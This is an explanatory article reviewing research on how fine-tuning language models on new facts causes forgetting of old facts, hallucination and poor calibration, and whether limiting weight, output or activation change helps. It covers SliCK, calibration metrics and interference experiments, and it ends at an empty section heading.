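# Does Limiting Change During Fine-Tuning Trade New Knowledge for Honesty?

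## What is being traded: new knowledge, old knowledge and honesty

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Companies and researchers use it to adapt a general model to a particular job, and sometimes to teach it facts missing from its original training. Teaching facts this way can cause the model to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, and can make it less likely to say when it does not know something. Some remedies limit how much training can change the model. Such a limit might protect old knowledge while still letting the model learn new facts, or it might protect old knowledge only by preventing the model from learning them.

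### How a model learns, and why it forgets

Pre-training comes first. The model processes a vast collection of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning keeps this objective and changes the data to pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the loss that training minimises as

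$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. With natural logarithms, a response to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a response at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Unfamiliar facts therefore tend to pull much harder on the weights than familiar ones. The formula also has no term for anything outside the training pairs. Facts from pre-training do not appear in it, and neither does the question of whether the model had any basis for the answer it is learning to give.

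In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). Three years later, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and found that even a little training on the second set drastically damaged what the networks had learned from the first. They called the effect catastrophic because people forget far less. The same network can learn both sets when training mixes them, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) attributes it to the mismatch between past and current data: the more steps training takes on the current data alone, the less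 likely those steps are to suit the past data too.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines stability as the ability to keep performing on earlier tasks and plasticity as the ability to learn from new data. Methods that improve stability often impair plasticity, a conflict known since the 1980s as the stability-plasticity dilemma. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to facts. It measures factual plasticity as accuracy on the training facts that the model did not know beforehand, and factual stability as accuracy on facts that the model already knew and did not see during fine-tuning. Researchers determine which facts a model knows by sampling its answers to each question several times before fine-tuning.

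### Four outcomes that can fail separately

Accuracy on new and old facts does not measure honesty, which has several meanings in this field. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) uses it as an umbrella term for overlapping ideas, including truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the definitions to two requirements. An honest model has self-knowledge, meaning it can tell what it knows from what it does not, and it expresses its knowledge faithfully. Four outcomes of fine-tuning on new facts are therefore worth checking: whether the model learns the new facts, still answers questions about the old ones, can tell what it does not know, and says so.

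Suppose a museum fine-tunes a model on its catalogue. Before fine-tuning, the model can name the painters of famous works but has no information about the catalogue, and it answers "I don't know" when a visitor asks about an unfamiliar painting.

- Learning fails alone if the model never picks up the catalogue and goes on admitting its ignorance. It is as honest as before, and the museum has wasted its money.
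- Retention fails alone if the model learns the catalogue, loses the painter of a famous portrait, and tells the visitor that it is no longer sure.
- Self-knowledge fails alone if the model keeps both bodies of fact but has lost track of where they end. A painting from some other museum now produces the same internal certainty as one from the catalogue, and the model faithfully reports that certainty.
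- Expression fails alone if the model's internal activations still differ between paintings it can attribute and paintings it cannot, while its text supplies a name every time.

Failures of self-knowledge and of expression look alike to a visitor because both produce a confident wrong name. Researchers tell them apart with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect information in a model's activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, used probes to argue that fine-tuning mainly damages expression. Failures can also occur together. When the model confidently names the wrong painter for the famous portrait, retention and honesty have both failed. Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" for any incorrect answer to a question the model previously got right, so their count records lost facts but not how confident the model was.

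Models already in use can have similar knowledge but hallucinate at very different rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a graph of facts about people, places and other entities, sorts responses into correct descriptions, hallucinations and abstentions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference descriptions 38.80% of the time, which suggests equal breadth of knowledge. But Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of questions and Gemma on 58.67%, almost entirely because Llama abstained more often. By subtraction, Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. The most accurate model on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is also not the one that hallucinates least. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest factual accuracy, 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate.

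That leaderboard uses a different denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper behind it, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Recomputed that way, the KGHaluBench figures become roughly 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma. This definition suits a study of fine-tuning better, because learning more facts does not by itself improve a model's score. Scoring only correct answers rewards guessing, as *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, points out, because a guess sometimes earns a point that an abstention would not.

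*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, provides evidence of a gap between models' self-knowledge and what they express. Models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether such a concept exists and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since asking for a meaning presupposes that there is one. Refusal counts alone can mislead, because models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones. Shi and colleagues account for this by subtracting the refusal rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones. A model that declines 80% of unanswerable questions and 60% of answerable ones scores 20 points, while one that declines 50% and 5% scores 45. The second model scores higher because it better distinguishes questions it can answer from those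 it can't, even though it declines fewer unanswerable ones.

### Measuring confidence

A model can express degrees of confidence between a flat answer and a refusal. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Confidence can be measured from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, a percentage it states in words, or behaviour such as hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these signals are not interchangeable. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated percentages are not, and most users see only the text.

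The commonest measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

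$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

For example, a model that gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and gets 70 right has an ECE of $|0.70 - 0.90| = 0.20$, because all the answers fall into one bin. Its Brier score is the average of $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ for each right answer and $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ for each wrong one, which is $(70 \times 0.01 + 30 \times 0.81)/100 = 0.25$. Lower is better on both measures.

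If the same model gave every answer 70% confidence, its ECE would fall to zero, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the 30 errors. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that ability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet. Someone draws one right and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The table compares four ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers, 70 of which are right.

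| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 99% and 90% on those same two groups | 0.245 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so it cannot be used to tell which model to trust. The model in the last row ranks answers as well as the one above it, but its confidence scores are badly inflated. Only the Brier score penalises both poor ranking and inflated confidence, though it combines them into one figure. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident answers can offset each other within a wide bin.

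An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. A model that is right 90 times out of 100 but always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of 0.30, while a model that is right 40 times and always reports 40% has an ECE of 0. Sarfati and colleagues found overconfidence, which is more dangerous than underconfidence, in a model fine-tuned to forecast events. Probes on its activations gave much better calibrated estimates than the percentages it stated, so the model contained some of the information missing from those percentages. Few developers publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in reports on nine recent model families, although the reports included dozens of capability and safety benchmarks.

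### Three places to restrict change

A method can limit change in a model's weights, its predictions or its intermediate features. *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (Smith, Tian and colleagues, 2022) compares penalties on all three.

A weight penalty adds a term to the loss, such as $\sum_j F_j(\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})^2$, that grows as the weights move away from their old values $\theta_{0,j}$. The factor $F_j$ can be 1 for all weights, or larger for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks. Freezing a weight is equivalent to making its $F_j$ infinite.

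An output penalty leaves the weights free to move and compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to possible responses. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the old model, asked which country Milan is in, gives Italy a probability of 0.8 and everything else 0.2, and fine-tuning shifts this to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is $0.8\ln 2 + 0.2\ln\tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 0.33. A penalty of this kind acts only on the prompts that training feeds into it. If those are all new questions, it protects the answer about Milan indirectly or not at all.

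The third place is the model's internal activations, the vectors it computes between prompt and response. Change in these vectors is called representational change. It is often measured by cosine drift, $1 - \cos(h_0, h_\theta)$, where $h_0$ and $h_\theta$ are the vectors for the same input before and after training. Drift is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. Researchers can penalise representational change directly, and Smith and colleagues test one such penalty, but most methods restrict weights or outputs, so their effect on representations is indirect and has to be measured separately. Kaplan and colleagues measured it for an output penalty and found that drift on previously known entities levelled off near 5%, compared with about 11% under ordinary fine-tuning on the same new facts.

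Activations that seem to have drifted little can still have changed a good deal. Chopra fine-tuned a small Gemma model on four separate tasks and found that the cosine similarity between old and new activations was 0.96 or higher throughout. Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each vector into a small number of more interpretable features. Similarity measured on those features was as low as 0.557.

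Conversely, a model can fail at the output while much of the information survives in its activations. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught models a sequence of text-classification tasks and measured forgetting. The models' own output layers showed severe forgetting. A new classifier trained on the frozen activations recovered nearly everything, and a measure of how well the activations separated the classes showed an intermediate amount of forgetting. The tasks involved category labels, so the result may not carry over fully to individual facts, but it does mean that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has lost a fact.

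Output change looks like the best single predictor of forgetting so far, but an imprecise one in language models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that KL divergence on the new task, a measure of output change, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-recognition network. Measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, and measures of activation change for 52% to 55%. In their language-model experiments, the figure for KL fell to 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation on a straight-line fit. Both studies measured forgetting as lower scores on general benchmarks, and neither tested whether a model with small output change remains calibrated or willing to abstain.

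### A fair comparison

A constraint strong enough to stop all learning would also stop the forgetting that learning causes, so a high score on old facts proves little by itself. To account for this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models under each method with different settings, then compared how much earlier ability each method preserved at the same level of new-task performance. The same design works for facts and for honesty. It can test whether a constrained model stays more accurate on old facts, better calibrated and readier to admit ignorance than an unconstrained model that has learned the same number of new facts.

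Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early also limits how much the model changes, so a fair test would compare a constrained model that has learned 60% of the new facts with an ordinary run stopped when it has learned 60% of them. If the two perform equally well, a shorter training run would have done as much as the constraint. Both models must also be tested on the same questions, including some that neither can answer, and their confidence scores must cover the same items. Otherwise, a model that declines the hard questions will look better calibrated only because its scores cover easier ones.

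## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it did not know

Researchers had often conjectured that training a model to give answers it has no basis for would teach it to make answers up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this under controlled conditions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, and several later studies reuse their design. To find facts that were new to the model, they sorted facts by questioning it. Searching the pre-training text would not have been enough, because a model does not retain everything it was trained on.

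### Sorting facts into four categories

Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), starts with a question whose correct answer is on record and proceeds in four steps.

1. Write ten prompts for the question. Each prompt opens with four other questions and their answers, a different four each time, to show the model the expected format.
2. Collect the model's greedy answer to each prompt, meaning the answer it produces by taking the most probable token at every step. This gives ten answers.
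3. Draw 16 more answers to each prompt with some randomness, so that less probable tokens sometimes come through. This gives another 160.
4. Compare all 170 answers with the correct one and assign the fact to a category.

| Category | Greedy answers | Randomly sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not used | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not used | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
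| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The categories are a little noisy. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the same categorization procedure twice on a model without training it in between. About 9% of the facts rated HighlyKnown the first time dropped to MaybeKnown the second time, and none dropped further. A one-category drop after fine-tuning may therefore be due to chance, but a drop of two or more is much harder to explain that way.

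Gekhman and colleagues applied SliCK to a model from Google's PaLM 2 family, using EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions about people, places and works. They trained on 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is, and kept seven other kinds, such as who founded an organisation, for testing. Every training set contained 6,142 questions. The researchers varied the share of Unknown facts and drew the rest from the three known categories.

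### The harm comes when the model fits the new facts

The model learned unknown facts slowly. When a training set contained both known and unknown facts, the model fitted most of the known examples while it still got most of the unknown ones wrong. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked at about that point, then fell as it fitted the unknown examples too with further training.

Training sets with more unknown facts gave worse models. The unknown facts may have done the damage, or, because the sets were all the same size, they may have just taken the place of known facts that might have helped. To separate these explanations, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown examples from each training set and trained again on the rest. When they stopped training at peak performance (early stopping), the deletion made almost no difference, so the unknown examples had done little harm by that point.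 When they trained until the model had fitted all the training examples, the models trained without unknown examples did clearly better.

The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for models trained on one category at a time. The overall figures look low because many test questions are about facts the model never knew.

| Training facts | All questions, early stopping | All questions, fully fitted | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, fully fitted |
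|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The overall accuracy of the model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. On questions that the original model had answered correctly under all ten prompts, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training on WeaklyKnown facts also did considerable harm, so even facts that are not entirely new can be harmful.

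To put a size on the effect, Gekhman and colleagues recorded accuracy after each pass through the training data, along with how many known and unknown examples the model had fitted by then. A straight-line model described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$).

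For a training set of half known and half unknown facts, the equation predicts $36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 = 40.6\%$ once the model has fitted all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. After the model has fitted the unknown facts too, the prediction falls to $40.6 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4\%$, slightly below the starting value of 36.9%, so learning the unknown facts cancels the entire gain from the known ones. The linear equation is only an approximation at the extremes. It predicts 28.6% for a fully fitted set of unknown facts, but the measured figure was 25.8%.

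The damage also extended to the seven kinds of fact that were absent from training, so it is more than a confusion among facts of one kind. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at saying who founded an organisation. For these questions, the same equation has coefficients of 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. The effect is less than half as strong as it is for the kinds of fact included in training.

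Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model. Kaplan and colleagues have since reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They found a loss of about 15 points on old facts, and no loss when they left out the unknown facts.

### Early stopping, filtering and the choice of facts

Given these results, a developer can protect the model's existing knowledge by stopping training at the peak, or by running SliCK first and removing the unknown examples. Early stopping works because it ends training before the model has learned most of the unknown facts, while filtering removes them from the training data. Either method is sensible when fine-tuning is meant to teach a format or style, but not when the goal is to teach new facts, such as the contents of a museum's catalogue.

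Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6% against 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, so keeping only the facts the model knows best is not the best filter. Nearly all of the gain came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions stayed above 98% either way. A plausible explanation is that MaybeKnown examples give the model more practice at retrieving facts it can only sometimes recall, and training has less to add because the model already holds those facts.

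Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar ordering in Llama models. They graded facts by how often the model completed them correctly before fine-tuning, then fine-tuned on 1,920 examples from one grade at a time. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 57.5% after training on facts it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time, 53.9% after training on its best-known facts, and 45.5% after training on facts it had never completed correctly. On the best-known test questions, accuracy was 83.5% after training on the never-completed facts and 93.2% after training on the best-known facts. Each model saw its examples only once, so stopping after a single pass evidently does not always prevent harm from training on unknown facts.

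Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts also has side effects. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts alone, then reclassified what it knew. About 21% of the facts that were HighlyKnown before training dropped at least one category. Retesting noise could explain a little under half of that, but 9% dropped two or more categories, which did not happen to any fact in the retest. In Llama-3-8B only about 1% dropped that far, so the size of this effect depends heavily on the model or on chance variation in training.

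Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely consists of single facts with short answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied filtering to the long replies in a public set of assistant conversations. They split each reply into separate claims, had another model write five questions about each claim, and checked whether Qwen3-4B, the model to be trained, could consistently recall the answers. Of the claims that called for factual knowledge, 79.4% counted as known. Becker and colleagues then built three training sets with the same prompts and number of refusals, varying only the share of known claims among the facts they kept.

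| Known claims in training | Biographies refused, of 500 | Correct claims | Correct share of all claims made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The fully filtered model made fewer false claims than the half-filtered one, but it also gave far less correct information. Its percentage is better partly because it declined 43% of the biographies and the percentage covers only those it wrote. Becker and colleagues found that, in the main version of their filtering method, the refused biographies were almost all of people about whom an ordinarily fine-tuned model made false claims. The refusals were therefore mostly appropriate, though on a second test the model also refused some well-known subjects.

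The correct share barely changed when the proportion of known claims rose from none to half, and the improvement came between half and all. Gekhman and colleagues had found a straight-line relationship. Replies in the fully filtered set were also longer, averaging 16.5 claims against 12.6 in the set with no known claims, because unknown claims were scarcer than known ones. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, so the shape of the curve is uncertain, but it suggests that a partial filter may achieve little in long-form writing.

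### When every fact of one kind is new

SliCK can only infer what a model knows. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) controls what the model knows by using invented facts. Its dataset, Biography-Reasoning, describes 3,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major (the subject they studied). The researchers first further pre-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people. They used facts about half of those 2,000 as the known facts in fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The model saw nothing about the remaining 1,000 people until fine-tuning.

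The researchers then trained a baseline model only on questions about known people. For each of four other models, they replaced all the questions of one type, such as birth years, with questions about unknown people and left the other three types unchanged. The table shows accuracy on the test people for the replaced question type, and on a set of real questions from EntityQuestions, where the baseline scored 19.9%.

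| Type made entirely new | Same type, baseline | Same type, after the change | Real questions, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected type fell by half or more. Accuracy on the other three types fell by at most about three points, probably because training still included known examples of them. Training included no known examples of the real questions, and accuracy on those fell by two to six points.

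Dang and colleagues also replaced only part of one type of question with unknown facts, starting at 5%. When they kept the remaining known questions of that type, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only once unknown facts dominated. When they deleted the remaining known questions, leaving a small type made up entirely of new facts, accuracy collapsed even at low replacement rates. At 5%, new facts would make up less than 2% of such a training set. The overall share of new facts is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and a developer should check whether any one type of fact is entirely new. For example, a museum that fine-tunes a model on its catalogue would benefit from including some famous paintings whose painters the model can already name.

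Deleting the known questions also removes practice in answering that type of question, and the equation from Gekhman and colleagues shows that known examples raise accuracy by themselves. This study measures all losses against a model that had such practice, so some of the apparent damage may come from the missing practice.

The same objection applies to a disagreement about when the loss occurs. In the Biography-Reasoning experiments, one pass through the data cut same-type accuracy by 52% relative to the baseline, and 20 passes cut it by 49%. The model answered only about half of the unknown training questions correctly after three passes, and it needed 20 to exceed 95%. Accuracy therefore fell well before the model had learned most of the new facts, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found unknown facts nearly harmless at that stage. Missing practice could explain this early loss. So could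 the fragility of the old facts, which the model had only recently learned from a set of reworded biographies, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' PaLM 2 model had learned its facts in full pre-training.

The pattern also holds for facts from ordinary pre-training. When Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment on four kinds of real fact from EntityQuestions, same-type accuracy fell by 37% on average, which is less than for the invented people but still a large loss. Larger models also lost accuracy on the invented facts, by 81% for Qwen3-8B and 74% for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers trained these two models with different settings, so the results don't allow a clean comparison by size.

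Training on new facts also did harm when the facts were part of reasoning exercises. One exercise asked for the tenth anniversary of a person's death, which requires recalling the year of death and adding ten. After training on this exercise with people the model did not know, its accuracy on the exercise fell from 67.7% to 9.1% for people it had known. Dang and colleagues then reworded the exercises to find out why the damage spreads from one task to another. The model lost 16.6% of its accuracy on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7% on variants with the same meaning in different words. Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning, at least for questions built from templates like these.

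### Less attention to the name, and a late repair

To answer a question about a person, a model has to use the person's name. Dang and colleagues measured how much it did so through attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. They took the attention on the name as the model produced the first token of the answer, averaged over the middle and later layers. This attention declined as the share of unknown facts grew, and accuracy declined with it. A model that gives less weight to the name relies more on the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone, so it can answer with a plausible university that someone else attended.

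To test whether the decline in one measure caused the decline in the other, the researchers added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before fine-tuning. They trained until the model answered 95% of the training questions correctly or had made ten passes through the training data. The model's performance fell much less on both old facts of the affected type and the real questions. This is an early sign that limiting change can protect old facts in some way other than by stopping training early.

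A model trained only on known facts under the same penalty lost 3.67% of its accuracy, because such training normally increases attention to names and the penalty prevented that too. Attention to names also does not fully explain the penalty's protective effect. On the real questions, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, yet accuracy improved, so something else in the attention layers must have contributed.

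If known facts strengthen attention to names, finishing with them might undo some of the harm. Dang and colleagues call this method KnownPatch. They trained one model on unknown facts of all four types followed by a small number of known facts, and another on the same examples in shuffled order. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, the first model's accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone, and its accuracy on the real questions was slightly higher than that model's. Even 5% at the end worked substantially better than shuffling. The method also helped with a type of fact left out of the final stage, so it does more than remind the model of particular answers.

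KnownPatch needs few extra resources and no change to the loss. But the reported comparisons test old facts, so they don't show how many of the new facts the model retains after the final stage. Training on known facts last could weaken its recall of the new ones, just as training on new facts weakened its recall of the old ones. The results are good evidence that much of the damage is reversible, but until someone tests the new facts after the final stage, they are weaker evidence that a model can keep those facts without the damage.

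### What a wrong answer shows

Except for the biographies that Becker and colleagues collected, these scores come from settings where the model always answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore count any loss of accuracy on old questions as hallucination. But when the model gives a wrong answer, it may still have the correct fact stored and fail to retrieve it.

Models can fail to recall facts they have stored even when nobody has fine-tuned them on new facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening of a Wikipedia passage and checked whether they could complete a fact in its original context. They then asked about the same fact in plain questions, worded in several ways. By the first test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but on the second they failed to recall 25–33% of all the facts when they answered without intermediate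 reasoning. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Some facts that SliCK labels Unknown may therefore be stored, and some that fine-tuning seems to destroy may only have become harder to recall. The success of KnownPatch also suggests that facts can remain stored after fine-tuning, since a few known examples could hardly restore facts that they do not contain.

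The score alone also doesn't show that a model is dishonest, because a model that can't decline has to name a county for every town, however little confidence it has in the answer. To test honesty, researchers need a record of that confidence or a model that can decline. They can train a model to decline by relabelling the unknown examples as "I don't know".

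## Why new facts damage old ones

A fine-tuned model that puts Milan in Greece may have learned to guess, run out of room for old facts, or damaged what it stored about Milan while learning about a similar place. If fine-tuning teaches the model to guess, changing the training answers should help more than limiting how much the model changes. If the model runs out of room, a constraint can protect old facts only by keeping new ones out. A constraint is most promising for the third problem, interference, in which learning a new fact damages a stored one that shares internal structure with it. In principle, a method could prevent that damage and still let the model learn the new fact.

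### Habit, capacity and interference

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out the habit explanation in a 2023 talk. In an example reported by The Decoder, a fine-tuning set contains a question asking for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". Training on this example teaches a model to report what it knows if it saw the fact in pre-training, but to answer without knowing if it didn't. The answer is correct in both cases, so someone checking the data would find nothing wrong with it.

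Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an unfamiliar question and answer can either memorise that pair, which does no harm, or generalise from it and learn to make up plausible answers. Fine-tuning is supposed to make the model generalise, so the harm occurs when training works as intended.

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, had already put a similar argument in terms of probability. A human demonstrator acts on some information $h$ that the model lacks. The model can only imitate the demonstrator's behaviour $x$ averaged over what $h$ might be:

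$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling from this distribution is the same as picking a value of $h$ at random, in proportion to the probability the model assigns it, and then acting as if that value had been observed. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a town being in Greece and 40% to it being in Italy. If it is trained to imitate people who looked the town up, it will say "Greece" 60% of the time and "Italy" 40% of the time, always as confidently as they did.

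A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay raises a good objection. The argument makes sense if fine-tuning adjusts only the last layers, which turn stored knowledge into answers. But full fine-tuning also changes the stored knowledge, so enough training on "Solo" should turn it into something the model knows. The experiments in the previous section found that models do learn new facts this way, but that makes it harder to see why they should lose old ones.

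New facts may damage old ones because a model has limited space. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on controlled collections of facts and found that they can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (model weight). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model near its limit would have to lose old facts to store new ones.

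According to the interference explanation, learning a new fact can damage old ones because the model represents similar things in similar ways, so a change meant for one also affects the others. This can happen even if the model still has room for more facts.

| Explanation | When old facts should suffer | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Whenever the model learns to answer without knowledge, whatever the names | Training answers that admit ignorance |
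| Capacity | When there are many new facts, whatever the names | A larger model or fewer facts |
| Interference | When new names resemble old ones, and more so with more facts | Blocking the effect on similar names |

The explanations can all be partly true. The next experiment tests the habit explanation in its simplest form, as given in the table.

### Bergadena and the random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues separated the effect of the number of new facts from the effect of their names resembling real ones. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the countries of many invented places. For one set of places, they split real place names into tokens and recombined the pieces, so that Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena". They discarded any result that was a real place. For the other set, they used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Everything else stayed the same. Both sets used the same question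 wording and had real countries as answers, assigned at random in roughly equal numbers.

The model learned every invented fact in both sets, at every size from a thousand to a million, and kept at least 90% accuracy on the known facts in its training data. Its accuracy on known places left out of training fell from its peak by 39 points with a million name-like places and by about 4 with a million identifiers. With name-like places the loss grew steeply as the researchers added facts, but with identifiers it stayed between 0 and 4 points at every size.

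The type of answer made little difference. In another experiment with a million facts, Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels. Name-like place names caused losses of 38 to 41 points with every type of answer, and identifiers caused losses of about 4.

A shortage of space is unlikely to explain these results. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million answers take about 7.6 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold about 3 billion bits. Even if the model also had to store each identifier's eight random characters, which take another 32 bits, the total would be about 40 million bits, or 1.3% of its capacity. A completely full model could make room by losing about 1% of its contents, far too little to explain a 39-point loss. Space could explain the difference between name-like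 places and identifiers only if the places took up far more of it, and there is no obvious reason why they would. The 2-bit figure is a ceiling, and a short fine-tuning run may use space less efficiently, but that should affect both sets.

Names and identifiers differ in many ways besides resemblance to real places, so Kaplan and colleagues also tested two intermediate kinds of name. They made these by replacing one or two tokens of the recombined names with pieces of the random identifiers. They measured how similar each kind of name was to real cities inside the model before fine-tuning, then trained on 10,000 places of each kind.

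| Invented places | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Probe's estimate that it is a city | Loss on old facts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarities come from the model's last layer. Their order was the same at every layer except the earliest, and two smaller repeat measurements gave the same order. The probe is weaker evidence because it was reliable only in the last few layers, and only one of the repeats reproduced its ordering. Still, a measurement made before training correctly ranked the damage that training would do.

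### How one fact can overwrite another

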